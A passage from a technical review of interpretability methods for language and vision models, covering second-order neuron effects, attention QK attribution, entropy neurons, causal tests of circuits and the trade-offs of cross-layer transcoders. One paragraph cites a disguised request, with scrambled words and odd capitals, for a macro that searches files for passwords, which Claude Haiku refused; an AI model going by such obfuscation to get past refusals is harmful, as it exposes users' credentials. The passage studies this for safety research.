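Gandelsman and colleagues call the second row the "indirect effect", but it corresponds to McGrath and colleagues' total effect. Gandelsman and colleagues attribute the smaller loss of accuracy to self-repair. Later components cannot respond when only the second-order contributions are replaced, so the 29.6% reflects how much the intact model relies on this route, rather than how well it would do without these neurons.

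Each neuron had a significant second-order effect on fewer than 2% of images. For a given neuron, these effects also lay close to a single line, so the researchers could approximate them as

$$\phi_n(I) \approx x_n(I)\,r_n + b_n$$

where $r_n$ is a fixed direction, $x_n(I)$ is a number that depends on the image, and $b_n$ is the average effect. Substituting this approximation for every neuron in a layer hardly reduced accuracy.

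Words can describe $r_n$ because it lies in a space that images and text share. An algorithm selected a few phrases from a large pool so that the weighted sum of their vectors approximated $r_n$. With 128 phrases per neuron, the model almost regained its original accuracy. The top words for one neuron were "snowy", "frost", "closings" and "advent", and for another they were "motorhome", "yacht", "cirrus" and "cabriolet". A neuron with one output direction can therefore have several unrelated meanings.

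These overlaps can be used to predict CLIP's mistakes. If a neuron pushes the output towards both deer and some unrelated object, adding that object to a picture of a dog should make CLIP more likely to see a deer. The researchers generated such pictures, and CLIP mistook the dog for a deer in an average of 22.7 out of 100. The figure was 6.3 when they derived the descriptions from total effects, and 0.3 when they chose neurons at random. For four other pairs of classes, the second-order descriptions again caused the most mistakes, but only 5 to 8 per 100 pictures.

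The method leaves out any effect a neuron has on queries and keys. Language models also have no shared space for images and captions, but the unembedding matrix can replace $P$ when a head writes to the logits. If the head's output goes to another component instead, the researcher has to interpret that component too.

### The value route in assembling words

Tokenizers split many words into fragments, so a language model has to combine the fragments before it can use the word. Busigin and Pinter (2026), in *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, studied how Llama 2 7B does this. They took words that the model normally reads as one token and split them in two, for example "poor" into "po" and "or". They then measured the cosine similarity, near the end of the network, between the activations at the second fragment and those for the intact word.

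Some splits worked much better than others. "po|or" scored 0.91, but "err|or" scored only 0.48. These two share their second fragment, so any difference at that position must come from the first. The researchers patched activations from successful splits into failed ones and measured how far the result moved towards the successful word, from 0% (no change) to 100% (the patched run matches the successful one).

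Patching the attention output in layer 1 (the second layer, counting from zero) closed 53% of the gap. Most of this came from three heads:

| Patched heads | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|
| 27 | 17% |
| 24 and 28 together | 7% |
| 24, 27 and 28 together | 39% |

The separate effects add up to 24%, so 15 percentage points appear only when all three heads change together. Testing heads one at a time would have made this group look much less important than it is. The effect came almost entirely through the heads' values at the first fragment, and patching queries, keys or attention patterns had almost no effect.

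The heads' output would be hard to recognise as a word. Its average cosine similarity with the embedding of the intact word was 0.053, which is very weak, though above chance. Random directions in a space of 4,096 dimensions typically have similarities of about 0.016.

To find what uses this signal, Busigin and Pinter used pairs that share the first fragment, such as "fo|lder" (0.94) and "fo|od" (0.51). Patching the layer 1 attention output now closed only 1% of the gap, while patching the MLP output in that layer closed 53%. The heads therefore carry information about the first fragment, and the MLP combines it with the second. The heads write nearly the same vector in both members of these pairs, so their output does not indicate whether the combination will succeed.

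The researchers also scaled the MLP's output up and down. Similarity to the intact word rose smoothly from 0.78 with no output to 0.95 at the normal level, then fell as they increased it further. This is evidence against a simple lookup, in which the MLP would retrieve a stored word once the signal passed some threshold.

Longer words need their intermediate tokens to pass information along. Corrupting all the intermediate positions reduced similarity by up to 9% for words split into three tokens and 21% for words split into five. For five-token words, this reduction was 1.6 times the sum of the reductions from corrupting each position separately, so the intermediate positions partly compensate for each other. All these experiments compare a split word with its single-token version, so they don't cover the rare words and names that tokenizers always split.

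### Why a head attends where it does

Kamath and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a prompt about visiting "Aunt Sally" that ends at a second "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". In the attribution graph, a strong edge runs from features on the first "Sally" to the "Sally" logit. The graph shows that the model copied the name, but it doesn't show why the model attended to "Sally" instead of another word, because it treats attention patterns as constants.

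Kamath and colleagues fill this gap with QK attribution, which divides each attention score among pairs of features, as Ge and colleagues had done on GPT-2 small. This is possible because queries and keys are both linear functions of the residual stream, which sparse autoencoders break into features. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives the full expansion:

$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d}}\Big(\sum_i\sum_j z_i z'_j\,(q_i\cdot k_j) + \sum_i z_i\,(q_i\cdot k_b) + \sum_j z'_j\,(q_b\cdot k_j) + q_b\cdot k_b\Big)$$

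Here $z_i$ is the activation of feature $i$ at the token the head writes to, and $z'_j$ is the activation of feature $j$ at the token it may attend to. The vector $q_i$ is the query that feature $i$ would produce alone, and $k_j$ is the key that feature $j$ would produce alone. The vectors $q_b$ and $k_b$ come from the constant bias, and $d$ is the dimension of the head. In practice, the formula also has terms for whatever the autoencoders fail to reconstruct.

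Sorting these terms by size shows which pairs of features contribute most to the score. If 100 features are active at each token, there are 10,000 pairs to sort. Many models rotate queries and keys according to their positions, which affects the score in ways that the features do not capture.

Researchers also need to know which heads to examine. Kamath and colleagues therefore split each edge of the graph into head loadings, the amounts that individual heads contribute. For a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$, with activations $a_s$ and $a_t$ and directions $v_s$ and $v_t$, the part of the edge that passes through attention is

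$$\sum_h a_s\,a_t\,(v_t^\top W_{OV}^h\,v_s)\,A^h_{ts}$$

where $A^h_{ts}$ is the attention that head $h$ pays from the target's token to the source's. Each term in the sum is one head's loading.

This is impractical in a graph made only of transcoder features, because an edge can span many layers and pass through many different chains of heads. With 12 heads per layer and the option to skip any layer, an edge spanning five layers has $13^5$, or 371,293, possible chains. Kamath and colleagues avoid the problem by placing autoencoder features at every layer and drawing edges only between adjacent layers, so no edge can pass through more than one head in sequence.

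They also tried two methods that add sparse features for the attention layers, but reconstruction errors built up across layers until error nodes dominated the graphs. With the method they chose, however, effects through MLP blocks are no longer linear, so an edge may hold only for the prompt under study.

### What QK attribution found

In the "Aunt Sally" example, a small set of heads carried the name to the second "Aunt". Their scores came partly from features that match any name and partly from features that match the names of aunts and uncles.

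To test this, Kamath and colleagues reduced the "name of aunt or uncle" features on the "Sally" token, but only in the keys of the selected heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. The researchers had to alter 3% to 10% of all heads for this, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. They suspect that unfrozen heads compensate for the change, as in the Hydra effect.

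An earlier group of heads had brought the information about "Aunt" to the first "Sally". Their attention scores came mostly from "first name" features in the query and features for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." in the key, although someone looking only at their attention patterns might say that these heads attend to the previous token.

One head can also combine several independent matches. In a version of the prompt with "Aunt Mary Sue", "Mary" features in the query matched features for the token after "Mary", and features for the names of aunts and uncles matched each other. The cross terms between the two pairs were small. A 2026 article on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread describes a head that works like an induction head but matches sounds. At the end of "gleam", it attends to the line break after "dream", because a query feature for the "-ea" sound matches a key feature for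 a line break after an "ee" sound.

Haiku completes the French prompt *Le contraire de "petit" est "* ("The opposite of 'small' is") with "grand". The original attribution graph had edges from features for smallness to features for largeness, but it did not show how the model got from one to the other. QK attribution traced these edges to a few heads whose attention depends on "opposite" features in the query and "adjective" features in the key. When Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "opposite" features, the model began to predict words close to "small", such as "peu" and "faible". Suppressing the "adjective" features had a similar but weaker effect.

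For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the heads that select option B responded to "correct answer" features on the tokens of that option. These heads generally attended to correct answers, and did so more strongly when the context called for a choice. When the researchers weakened these features on option B and added them to A or C, the model's answer changed in line with their account. They could not establish how the model recognises the correct answer, because error nodes hid the relevant inputs.

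The LessWrong post *"Correct Answer Features" Cannot Explain Multiple Choice Capabilities* notes that this account cannot cover prompts that list the options before the question, because a model that reads from left to right cannot yet mark an option as correct when it reaches that option. In Llama 3 models, the heads with the largest direct effects suggested a similar mechanism whether the options came before or after the question. But the post acknowledges that a "correct answer" mechanism might work through indirect effects, which its analysis would miss.

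The clearest case for tracing attention comes from asking Haiku whether a banana is yellow. It answers "Yes", but if the prompt says "red" instead, it answers "No". In both graphs, features on the word "banana" feed into features that represent whether the statement is true, and the inputs to these features do not differ in any way that explains the two answers. The main difference is that one set of attention heads attends from the colour to "banana" when the two match, and another set does so when they don't.

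Kamath and colleagues weakened a "yellow" feature and strengthened a "red" one only in the queries of these heads. Attention shifted from the first set to the second, and the answer changed to "No". The same heads behaved similarly for "18+5=23", so their role is not specific to colours.

### Competition between positions

QK attribution explains a head's score for one token, but the attention weight also depends on the scores of the other tokens. A large contribution to the score may therefore have no effect on the attention weight.

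Suppose a head has only two tokens to attend to and gives "Sally" a score of 4 and "visiting" a score of 2. The softmax gives "Sally" a weight of 0.88. A query feature that adds 3 to both scores may be the largest term in the score for "Sally", but it leaves the weight at 0.88. A feature that subtracts 1 from the score for "visiting" raises the weight on "Sally" to 0.95, even though it is not among the terms for "Sally". Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms for every position, but have no automatic way to find the inhibitory ones that matter.

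*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* partly addresses this with ACC++, which divides each head's query-key matrix into separate directions and treats what one earlier component writes along one direction as a signal. It scores signals by their effect on the attention weight after the softmax, so a signal that raises all positions equally scores zero. It then removes the strongest signals until the weight falls below a threshold. For indirect objects in Gemma 2 2B, the resulting graphs averaged 87 nodes, compared with 688 for an earlier method that ignored the softmax.

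A language model wrote a short description of each signal, and a second step tested whether the description fitted contexts where the signal was strong better than it fitted random contexts. By this test, 63% of signals were interpretable in GPT-2 small, 50% in Pythia-160M and 31% in Gemma 2 2B. Passing shows only that a description fits better than chance, which is a low standard for a label.

Researchers who already have a label in mind can test it more directly. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) compare a head's queries with two sets of keys, one that has a chosen property and one that lacks it. The difference between the two averages isolates the directions through which that property affects attention. In Llama 3.1 8B, they studied heads that pick out items of a requested category, such as fruit or animals,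 from a list, and found that each category needed only one direction.

Swapping these parts of the keys between a fruit and an animal moved much of the attention from one to the other, while swapping random directions had far less effect. Some attention did not move, so the heads also use properties the researchers did not test.

### Replacing attention layers with sparse features

A single head may be the wrong unit to label. It may do several jobs, just as neurons often respond to many concepts, and it may share a job with other heads. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues trained sparse features that could each draw on the attention patterns of several heads. Restricting each feature to one head made the features harder to interpret, and two to four times as many had to be active to reach the same accuracy. But these features use the original model's attention patterns,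 so they cannot explain how those patterns arise.

He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, replace the whole attention layer with thousands of small heads trained to reproduce its output. Each of these Lorsa heads writes in only one direction. In Pythia-160M, about 6,000 Lorsa heads replace the 12 original heads in each layer, with only 64 active at each token. About a quarter of them do work that the original model spreads over several heads. For example, one Lorsa head continues repeated phrases only when the next word is "you", and in the original model two induction heads share this work almost equally.

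Given the prompt "36+62=", Llama 3.1 8B uses three Lorsa heads to move information about the first number to the end of the prompt. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, another to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and the third to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8. The only number all three respond to is 36. Each head also responds to other numbers, so it would be wrong to label any one of them "the head for 36" based on this prompt alone.

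Lorsa simplifies what a head copies more than where the head attends. Accuracy dropped when He and colleagues used fewer dimensions for queries and keys, so they kept the original number and let groups of Lorsa heads share queries and keys. Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* combines Lorsa with transcoders in attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B and lists the pairs of query and key features that contribute most to each Lorsa head's attention.

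A different approach is to change the model. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that further training made GPT-2's attention patterns much sparser. In the retrained model, 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of tokens accounted for 90% of an average edge in an attribution graph. The explanations are simpler, but they may not hold for the original model.

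### Neurons that switch heads off

Some neurons affect an attention head by giving it a token it can attend to with little effect on the output. A head's attention weights must add up to one, so it cannot ignore every token. Many heads instead put most of their attention on a special token at the start of the text. In the version of GPT-2 medium that Gurnee and colleagues studied, the median head copies 19.4 times less from this token than from an average token, so a head that attends mostly to it has almost no effect.

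Suppose a neuron raises a head's attention to the first token from 0.2 to 0.9 by changing only that token's score. The other tokens' combined share falls from 0.8 to 0.1, so the head copies an eighth as much from each of them.

To find such neurons, the researchers calculated the effect of each neuron's write on a head's score for the first token:

$$h_n = w_n^\top W_Q^\top k_{\text{first}}$$

Here $w_n$ is the neuron's output vector, scaled to length one, and $k_{\text{first}}$ is the head's key for the first token. A high value means the neuron should switch the head off, and a negative value means it should make the head more active.

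They then took the layer 4 neuron that scored highest for head 5.0 and removed its contribution to that head's input, leaving its other effects unchanged. When the neuron had been active, this made the head attend less to the first token and produce a larger output. The neuron's label therefore depends on what head 5.0 does and could not be found by ranking tokens. An attribution graph with frozen attention would not show this effect.

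### The normalisation route and entropy neurons

Even a neuron in the last layer can act indirectly. Gurnee and colleagues noticed one in GPT-2 medium with unusually large weights but almost no effect on the relative sizes of the logits. Training penalises large weights, so these would probably have shrunk if they served no purpose. The researchers suspected the neuron works through the final normalisation and called it an entropy neuron. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens.

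When the neuron is active, it makes the residual stream larger, mostly in directions that the unembedding ignores. The final normalisation then divides the whole stream by a larger number, which shrinks the differences between the logits. If the only two candidate tokens have logits of 4 and 2, the first has a probability of 0.88. If the normalisation factor rises by 25%, the logits become 3.2 and 1.6 and the probability falls to 0.83. The order of the tokens does not change, but the model becomes less confident.

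Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, tested this explanation in GPT-2 small. They replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in the model's loss, first with the normalisation factor free to change and then with it held fixed. The two results did not differ significantly for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but they differed substantially for six entropy neurons. For some of these six, the effect with the factor fixed was only a small fraction of the total.

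The weights support the same explanation. The residual stream of GPT-2 small has 768 dimensions, but the unembedding matrix maps about 12 of them to almost zero, and the entropy neurons write almost exclusively to these 12. Stolfo and colleagues found similar neurons in Llama 2 7B, Pythia, Phi-2 and Gemma 2B. They also found that entropy neurons reduce the model's confidence when it continues repeated text, which limits the loss when the repetition stops unexpectedly.

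Most methods for finding indirect contributors would miss entropy neurons. Attribution graphs treat the normalisation factors as constants, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* explains. McGrath and colleagues also fix the factor when they calculate total effects, so an entropy neuron would score close to zero on both direct and total effect. Counting how often an ablation changes the most likely token would also miss most of the effect. To detect entropy neurons, researchers have to measure loss or entropy while letting the normalisation factor change.

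### Choosing a label

These cases suggest the following procedure for labelling an indirect contributor:

1. Collect the contexts that activate it most strongly from ordinary text as well as from the task, together with some random contexts for comparison.
2. Patch its output separately into the values, queries and keys of later heads and into later MLP blocks. Repeat the ablation with the final normalisation fixed and then free to change.
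3. For the value route, multiply the component's output by the head's OV matrix before comparing it with tokens or later features. For the query and key routes, list the pairs of features behind the attention score, and check the scores of competing tokens as well.
4. Write a label that names the reader and the change, such as "reduces the name movers' attention to the repeated name".
5. Predict what will happen to both the reader and the output if the component changes along that route only. Test the prediction, and compare the result with the effect of changing a random direction by the same amount.
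6. If the effect is weak, repeat the test on groups of similar components.
7. Repeat the tests on prompts with different wording, word order and subject matter.

Step 3 separates what a head copies from where it attends because the two may depend on different features, as *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) points out. For example, a head might attend to a word because it is a name but copy information about the person's gender.

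Step 7 helps avoid naming a component only for what it does on the prompt that led to its discovery. Kamath and colleagues label heads by what they do on the prompt under study and expect the same heads to have other roles on other prompts. Even a well-established label can be incomplete. For example, He and colleagues note that successor heads, named for turning "Monday" into "Tuesday", also help with acronyms and copying.

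A head's role can change even within one task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* compared different versions of the indirect-object prompts and found that they fall into groups, with the same heads receiving different signals from one group to another. In GPT-2 small, the groups depend mainly on which name comes first, while in Pythia-160M they depend on smaller changes in wording. When given the prompts in other languages, the model reused many of the same heads, but the signals between them were often specific to one language.

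## Testing a recovered chain and choosing a method

Saying that component A affects the output through component B involves three claims: A changes B, B changes the output, and A affects the output because it changes B. The first two can be true when the third is false. For example, a falling boulder makes a hiker duck, and ducking keeps the hiker alive, but the hiker doesn't survive because of the boulder. Researchers therefore have to test the whole chain in the original model.

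### Changing A, blocking B and restoring the effect

A basic test has three steps:

1. Change A, recompute everything after it, and check that both B and the output change as predicted.
2. Change A again, but hold B at its original value. If A acts through B, its effect on the output should vanish.
3. Leave A alone and give B the value it took in step 1. The effect should return.

In the toy model, A writes 0.2 to the logit and sends B a signal, B adds 3.0 if it receives the signal, and C adds 1.8 if B writes nothing. The test gives these results:

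| Run | B's write | C's write | Logit | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 3.0 | 0 | 3.2 | – |
| A removed | 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| A removed, B held at its original value | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.2 |
| A intact, B set to its value without A | 0 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.2 |

B carries 1.2 of A's total effect of 1.4, and the remaining 0.2 is A's direct write. The chain passes the test even though self-repair by C hides more than half of A's contribution.

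In a real model, some of the effect usually remains after step 2 because A also affects the output through other routes. For example, on the prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas, holding the Texas features of Gemma 2 2B fixed should remove only part of the effect of changing "Dallas", because direct connections to Austin remain. The useful result is the size of that part. If the effect doesn't return in step 3, B may change along with A without affecting the output, or it may affect the output only when other components change too.

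Replacing B with a specific alternative is a more demanding test than removing it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) uses the Dallas prompt to explain why. The attribution graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku was only a hypothesis about the path from Dallas through Texas to Austin until researchers suppressed the Texas feature, activated one for California, and got the answer "Sacramento". Many kinds of damage could stop the model from answering "Austin", but few would make it answer "Sacramento". This swap tests the link from the state to the capital. Showing that "Dallas" activates the Texas features still requires step 1.

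A proposed chain also implies what an intervention should leave unchanged. In the graph for "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one path starts from the name and another from the word "sport". Ameisen and colleagues suppressed a group of features on each path in turn. Suppressing either group had a large effect on the "basketball" logit but a much smaller effect on the other group, which supports the claim that the two paths run in parallel.

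A similar test used Haiku's answer to 36 + 59. The graph has one pathway for the last digit and others for the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for a number ending in 6 disrupted the last-digit pathway and left the size pathways mostly intact. The answer changed from 95 to 98, as if the model had added 9 to 9 to get the last digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have given 92, but the model answered 91. The experiment is better evidence for separate pathways than for any exact account of how the last digit arises.

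### Constrained and iterative patching

Cross-layer transcoder features are awkward to patch because each one writes to several layers. Suppose a feature in layer 1 adds 1 to the output of layer 2 and 1 to the output of layer 3. In the original model, layer 3 may add its 1 in response to layer 2's output. If so, injecting 1 at layer 2 and letting the model run already causes layer 3 to add 1. Injecting another 1 at layer 3 then changes its output by 2, twice the correct amount.

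Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with a method they call constrained patching, which they use in their acronym experiments. They fix the MLP outputs over a range of layers, using values calculated in advance from the original run, and let the model compute normally after that range. Layer 3 in the example therefore changes by exactly 1.

The drawback is that features inside the range cannot pass on any change. If the range runs from layer 1 to layer 5, an intervention may alter a feature in layer 3, but fixing the outputs of layers 4 and 5 removes at least part of that feature's later effect. Extending the range to the last layer would leave no layer free to respond to the intervention. No single choice of range therefore measures a feature's entire effect.

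Iterative patching recomputes the features within the range, so a change in one feature can spread to others. This captures more of the effect, but only as the transcoders represent it. Each step also encodes and decodes the activations again, which adds errors. Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for checking a particular link because fewer indirect effects interfere with the result.

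### Why knock-on effects are the real test

When attention patterns and normalisation are frozen, deleting feature A's writes necessarily changes feature B's pre-activation by the value of the edge between them. Ameisen and colleagues say that such experiments are almost certain to confirm direct edges, and are guaranteed to do so when the patched range ends at the layer where B reads.

Feature B exists only in the transcoder, which imitates an MLP block in the original model, and B's activation measures that block's input. If the graph shows that A excites B, B excites C, and C raises the logit, suppressing A will lower B even if the transcoder imitates the block poorly. C will fall only if the original block responds to the change in its input roughly as B's decoder vector predicts, so the changes in C and in the output are the informative results.

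The published experiments test these knock-on effects only coarsely. Ameisen and colleagues usually altered several features together and checked whether later features changed in the expected direction. They tried different ranges of layers and reported the one with the largest effect. They often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values because setting them to zero changed the output too little. Each choice makes a positive result easier to obtain. A stricter test would choose the layer range and intervention strength on some prompts, then use the same settings on others.

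### How quickly replacement models go wrong

To compare whole models rather than selected chains, Ameisen and colleagues made the same small changes in the original 18-layer model and in its local replacement model. Each change altered an upstream feature, added a feature's encoder vector to the residual stream, or added a random vector. They then compared how each model's activations shifted in later layers.

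One layer after the change, the two shifts had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. These figures fit together. If two vectors have a cosine of 0.8, then even after rescaling one to match the other as closely as possible, the squared error is

$$1 - 0.8^2 = 0.36$$

So after one layer, the replacement model predicts the approximate size of the shift, but over a third of the shift, by squared length, is in directions it does not predict.

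The errors compound over later layers. The predicted direction drifts gradually, but the predicted size can become wildly wrong. The researchers suspect the size errors occur because the replacement model's normalisation factors are frozen. Larger transcoders reconstructed activations more accurately, but their predictions of these shifts were, if anything, slightly worse. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to whether a transcoder has captured the mechanism. The correlation of 0.72 between influence and ablation effects is compatible with these results, since a ranking can be largely correct despite large errors in size. For a long chain, it is safer to measure every intermediate feature in the original model than to check only the two ends.

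*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* raises a more general objection to the usual standard, which is to check that a transcoder's outputs match the original's. The outputs can match even if the two use different mechanisms. Addition may be an example. Lindsey and colleagues cite evidence that language models represent numbers along a helix and add them by trigonometric operations, but attribution graphs for the same task show features that act like entries in a lookup table, one for each kind of digit pair. Transcoders can break one continuous structure into many separate features because their training objective rewards them for preserving information but not its geometry.

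### Chains that end at an error node

If an important path leads back to an error node, the trace stops there, because nothing in the graph explains that node.

Ameisen and colleagues give an example where this makes the method fail. They asked Haiku to write a macro that searches files for passwords, disguising the request with irregular capitals and scrambled words, and Haiku refused. The graph shows refusal features at the start of the reply, but nearly all the nodes on the disguised words are error nodes, so it cannot show how the model recognised the request. Such text is rare in the transcoders' training data, which probably explains why they reconstruct it badly. Safety researchers often most want to understand unusual inputs like these.

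The problem also occurs on ordinary prompts. Lindsey and colleagues report that error nodes are often too prevalent to trace the important circuits. Fine-tuning the transcoders together did not help, and for one set of GPT-2 transcoders the replacement score fell from 0.723 to 0.705.

When a trace stops at an error node, researchers can patch the original MLP block at that position instead. This can show whether the block matters and which earlier heads feed it, but not which concepts it uses.

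### Steps that cross-layer transcoders skip

A missing step is harder to notice than an error node because the graph can look complete without it. Cross-layer transcoders are prone to omitting steps because a feature in an early layer can write directly to the output of a much later layer.

A small experiment demonstrates the problem in a network whose mechanism is known. Researchers set the weights of a two-layer network by hand so that it computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 or −1. XOR is true when its two inputs differ. The first layer has four neurons:

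$$e = \mathrm{ReLU}(a-b-1), \quad f = \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a-1), \quad g = \mathrm{ReLU}(c-d-1), \quad h = \mathrm{ReLU}(d-c-1)$$

If $a$ and $b$ differ, either $e$ or $f$ equals 1, and the same goes for $c$ and $d$ with $g$ and $h$. The second layer has one neuron:

$$i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e+f+g+h-1)$$

This equals 1 only when both pairs differ. The network therefore needs two steps, and removing the connection between its layers breaks it.

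The researchers trained both kinds of transcoder on all 16 possible inputs, and both reproduced the network's outputs perfectly. In the per-layer version, the second layer's features read $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the real neuron does. The cross-layer version used no second-layer features. It had eight working features in the first layer. Four of these each detected one of the four input combinations that make the whole expression true, and wrote the final answer straight to the second layer's output. A graph built from this transcoder would show the inputs causing the answer in one step, with the XOR results as a by-product.

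The sparsity penalty encourages this shortcut. In the formula that Ameisen and colleagues use, the penalty for an active feature depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a joined length of $\sqrt{4} = 2$, while four separate features that each write a vector of length 1 to one layer have a total length of 4. The tanh function in the formula widens the gap. With an activation of 1 and $c = 1$, the penalty is $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$ for the single feature and $4\tanh(1) \approx 3.05$ for the four separate ones. Once an early feature is active, letting it write to more layers therefore adds less to the penalty than activating new features later.

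The same researchers looked for signs of this in real language models. In GPT-2 small, their cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones. Per-layer transcoders, trained jointly in the same way, had similar numbers in every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, the researchers added up the positive edges from each layer to the most likely next token. With a cross-layer transcoder, nearly all of the total came from layers 0 and 1, whereas with per-layer transcoders it built up evenly across the layers.

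The choice of transcoder can also change the explanation. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell", and Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell" from memory. The graph built with per-layer transcoders has one group of late features for words about selling and another for present-tense verbs in lists. The verb features responded to 11 of 20 new lists of verbs and to none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them made the model predict "selling" instead. The researchers found no counterpart to them in the cross-layer graph, which mostly linked the answer to features for individual tokens. The per-layer graph therefore suggests that the model uses general grammar along with some memorised text, while the cross-layer graph suggests pure memorisation.

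One reader of this work objected that a single layer could compute the toy function, so it might not matter that the transcoder uses only one. The researchers replied that a transcoder should show how the original network gets its answer, and this network uses two steps. The same reader thought the licence example might show only that the transcoder had missed one feature. The researchers think the penalty makes such omissions systematic, but agree that they need more cases. Another reader argued that a wrong circuit matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs, and suggested running the toy transcoders on values other than 1 and −1. That experiment would be useful, but two different mechanisms can agree on every input.

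The evidence from real models is suggestive but not conclusive. A lookup table is easy to learn for 16 inputs but may be impossible to learn for ordinary text. Nobody knows the true circuit for the licence, so the intermediate step might be an artifact of the per-layer transcoders. But the verb features do affect the original model's output, and a complete graph should account for that effect.

The researchers propose several remedies:

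- Penalise the decoder vector for each layer separately, so that writing to four layers costs about as much as four features.
- Let each feature write only to the next few layers, such as five. This also makes training cheaper, but features could still skip steps within that range.
- Penalise large differences between layers in the number of active features. This could create spurious features in layers that do little.
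- Reward features whose activations track those of real neurons in the same layer.

They had not tested these systematically. Another researcher who tried the separate penalties on Qwen 3 saw little change in how active features were spread across layers, and found the penalty harder to tune.

Researchers can also test a suspected shortcut directly by removing the earlier layer's output from the later layer's input, while leaving it in the residual stream for everything else. The behaviour should mostly remain if the two layers merely reinforce the same feature, but break if the later layer transforms the earlier one's result.

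### The case for cross-layer transcoders

Despite this risk, cross-layer transcoders are useful because they merge the repeated features that lengthen per-layer graphs. In the Copenhagen example, the average path length was 2.3 with cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 with per-layer ones. Merging also makes a broken chain less likely. A per-layer trace can stop if the transcoders miss one of the seven Copenhagen features in a path, and merging those features into one avoids that gap.

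How much more accurate cross-layer transcoders are than per-layer ones depends on the measure. The cross-layer example had a much higher replacement score than the per-layer example (0.61 versus 0.37), but their completeness scores were almost equal (0.80 and 0.78). Lindsey and colleagues found that cross-layer transcoders generally had better replacement scores on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, even with similar numbers of parameters, but that per-layer ones were not dramatically worse.

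Per-layer and cross-layer transcoders differ less in tests of mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues found that the shifts caused by a change in the two kinds of replacement model had similar cosine similarities to the shifts in the original model. Per-layer transcoders had a lower squared error one layer after the change, but in the largest versions their errors grew slightly faster after that. *DifFRACT* used only per-layer transcoders and reported agreement with real ablations close to the earlier result for cross-layer transcoders, though it studied an image generator and used a somewhat different test.

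Skip transcoders are a possible compromise between per-layer and cross-layer transcoders, because their linear term can carry information forward without a decoder for every later layer. Lindsey and colleagues found that in GPT-2, skip transcoders reconstructed activations better than ordinary per-layer transcoders but did not give better replacement scores. In Llama 3.2 1B, they had some advantage over per-layer transcoders, though a smaller one than cross-layer transcoders had.

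A cross-layer feature needs, on average, about half as many decoder vectors as the model has layers, while a per-layer feature needs one. Ameisen and colleagues argue that the extra vectors are worthwhile because cross-layer transcoders need fewer features to reach the same performance. With equal training compute, their cross-layer transcoders matched or outperformed per-layer ones, depending on the measure. A reasonable way to use both is to find the main path in a cross-layer graph and then look for missing steps in a per-layer graph.

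### A check against a known mechanism

*Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, by the interpretability company Goodfire, compares a cross-layer transcoder with an earlier account of how GPT-2 small completes years. Hanna, Liu and Variengien had found MLP neurons that suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Goodfire trained a transcoder with 589,824 features, about 79 of which were active per token. When the transcoder replaced the MLP blocks, the model chose the same token as the original model 59% of the time.

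The researchers built a graph for "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and selected the features with the strongest edges to the ten most likely tokens. They then ran the prompt with about 100 different starting years to see which completions each feature promoted.

They found relevant features without the detailed patching the original study needed, but these features matched the task less neatly than the neurons did. One of the most influential promoted years above about 60 whatever the starting year, so it would favour 62 even after 90. Another was active only for starting years between 6 and 14. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. A fourth promoted even numbers after odd ones, and in ordinary text it responded to phrases such as "pros and cons" and "right or wrong".

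Some of this may come from choosing the features with a single prompt. Transcoders also tend to learn features that are too specific. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them.

A more basic limit is that the replication does not test whether cross-layer transcoders recover the chain of indirect contributors leading to the output. Goodfire selected features by their direct edges to the logits, looked only at the last token, and scored each feature by projecting its writes onto the vocabulary. The replication therefore supports the claim that these transcoders find relevant features near the output.

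### What circuit benchmarks measure

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, offer a broader comparison of methods for finding circuits. Their benchmark covers indirect objects, arithmetic, and two kinds of multiple-choice question in four language models. For each circuit, everything outside it takes its value from a counterfactual prompt. Faithfulness is then

$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}{m(\text{full model}) - m(\text{empty circuit})}$$

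where $m$ is the logit difference. A score of 1 means that the circuit prefers the correct answer exactly as strongly as the full model does.

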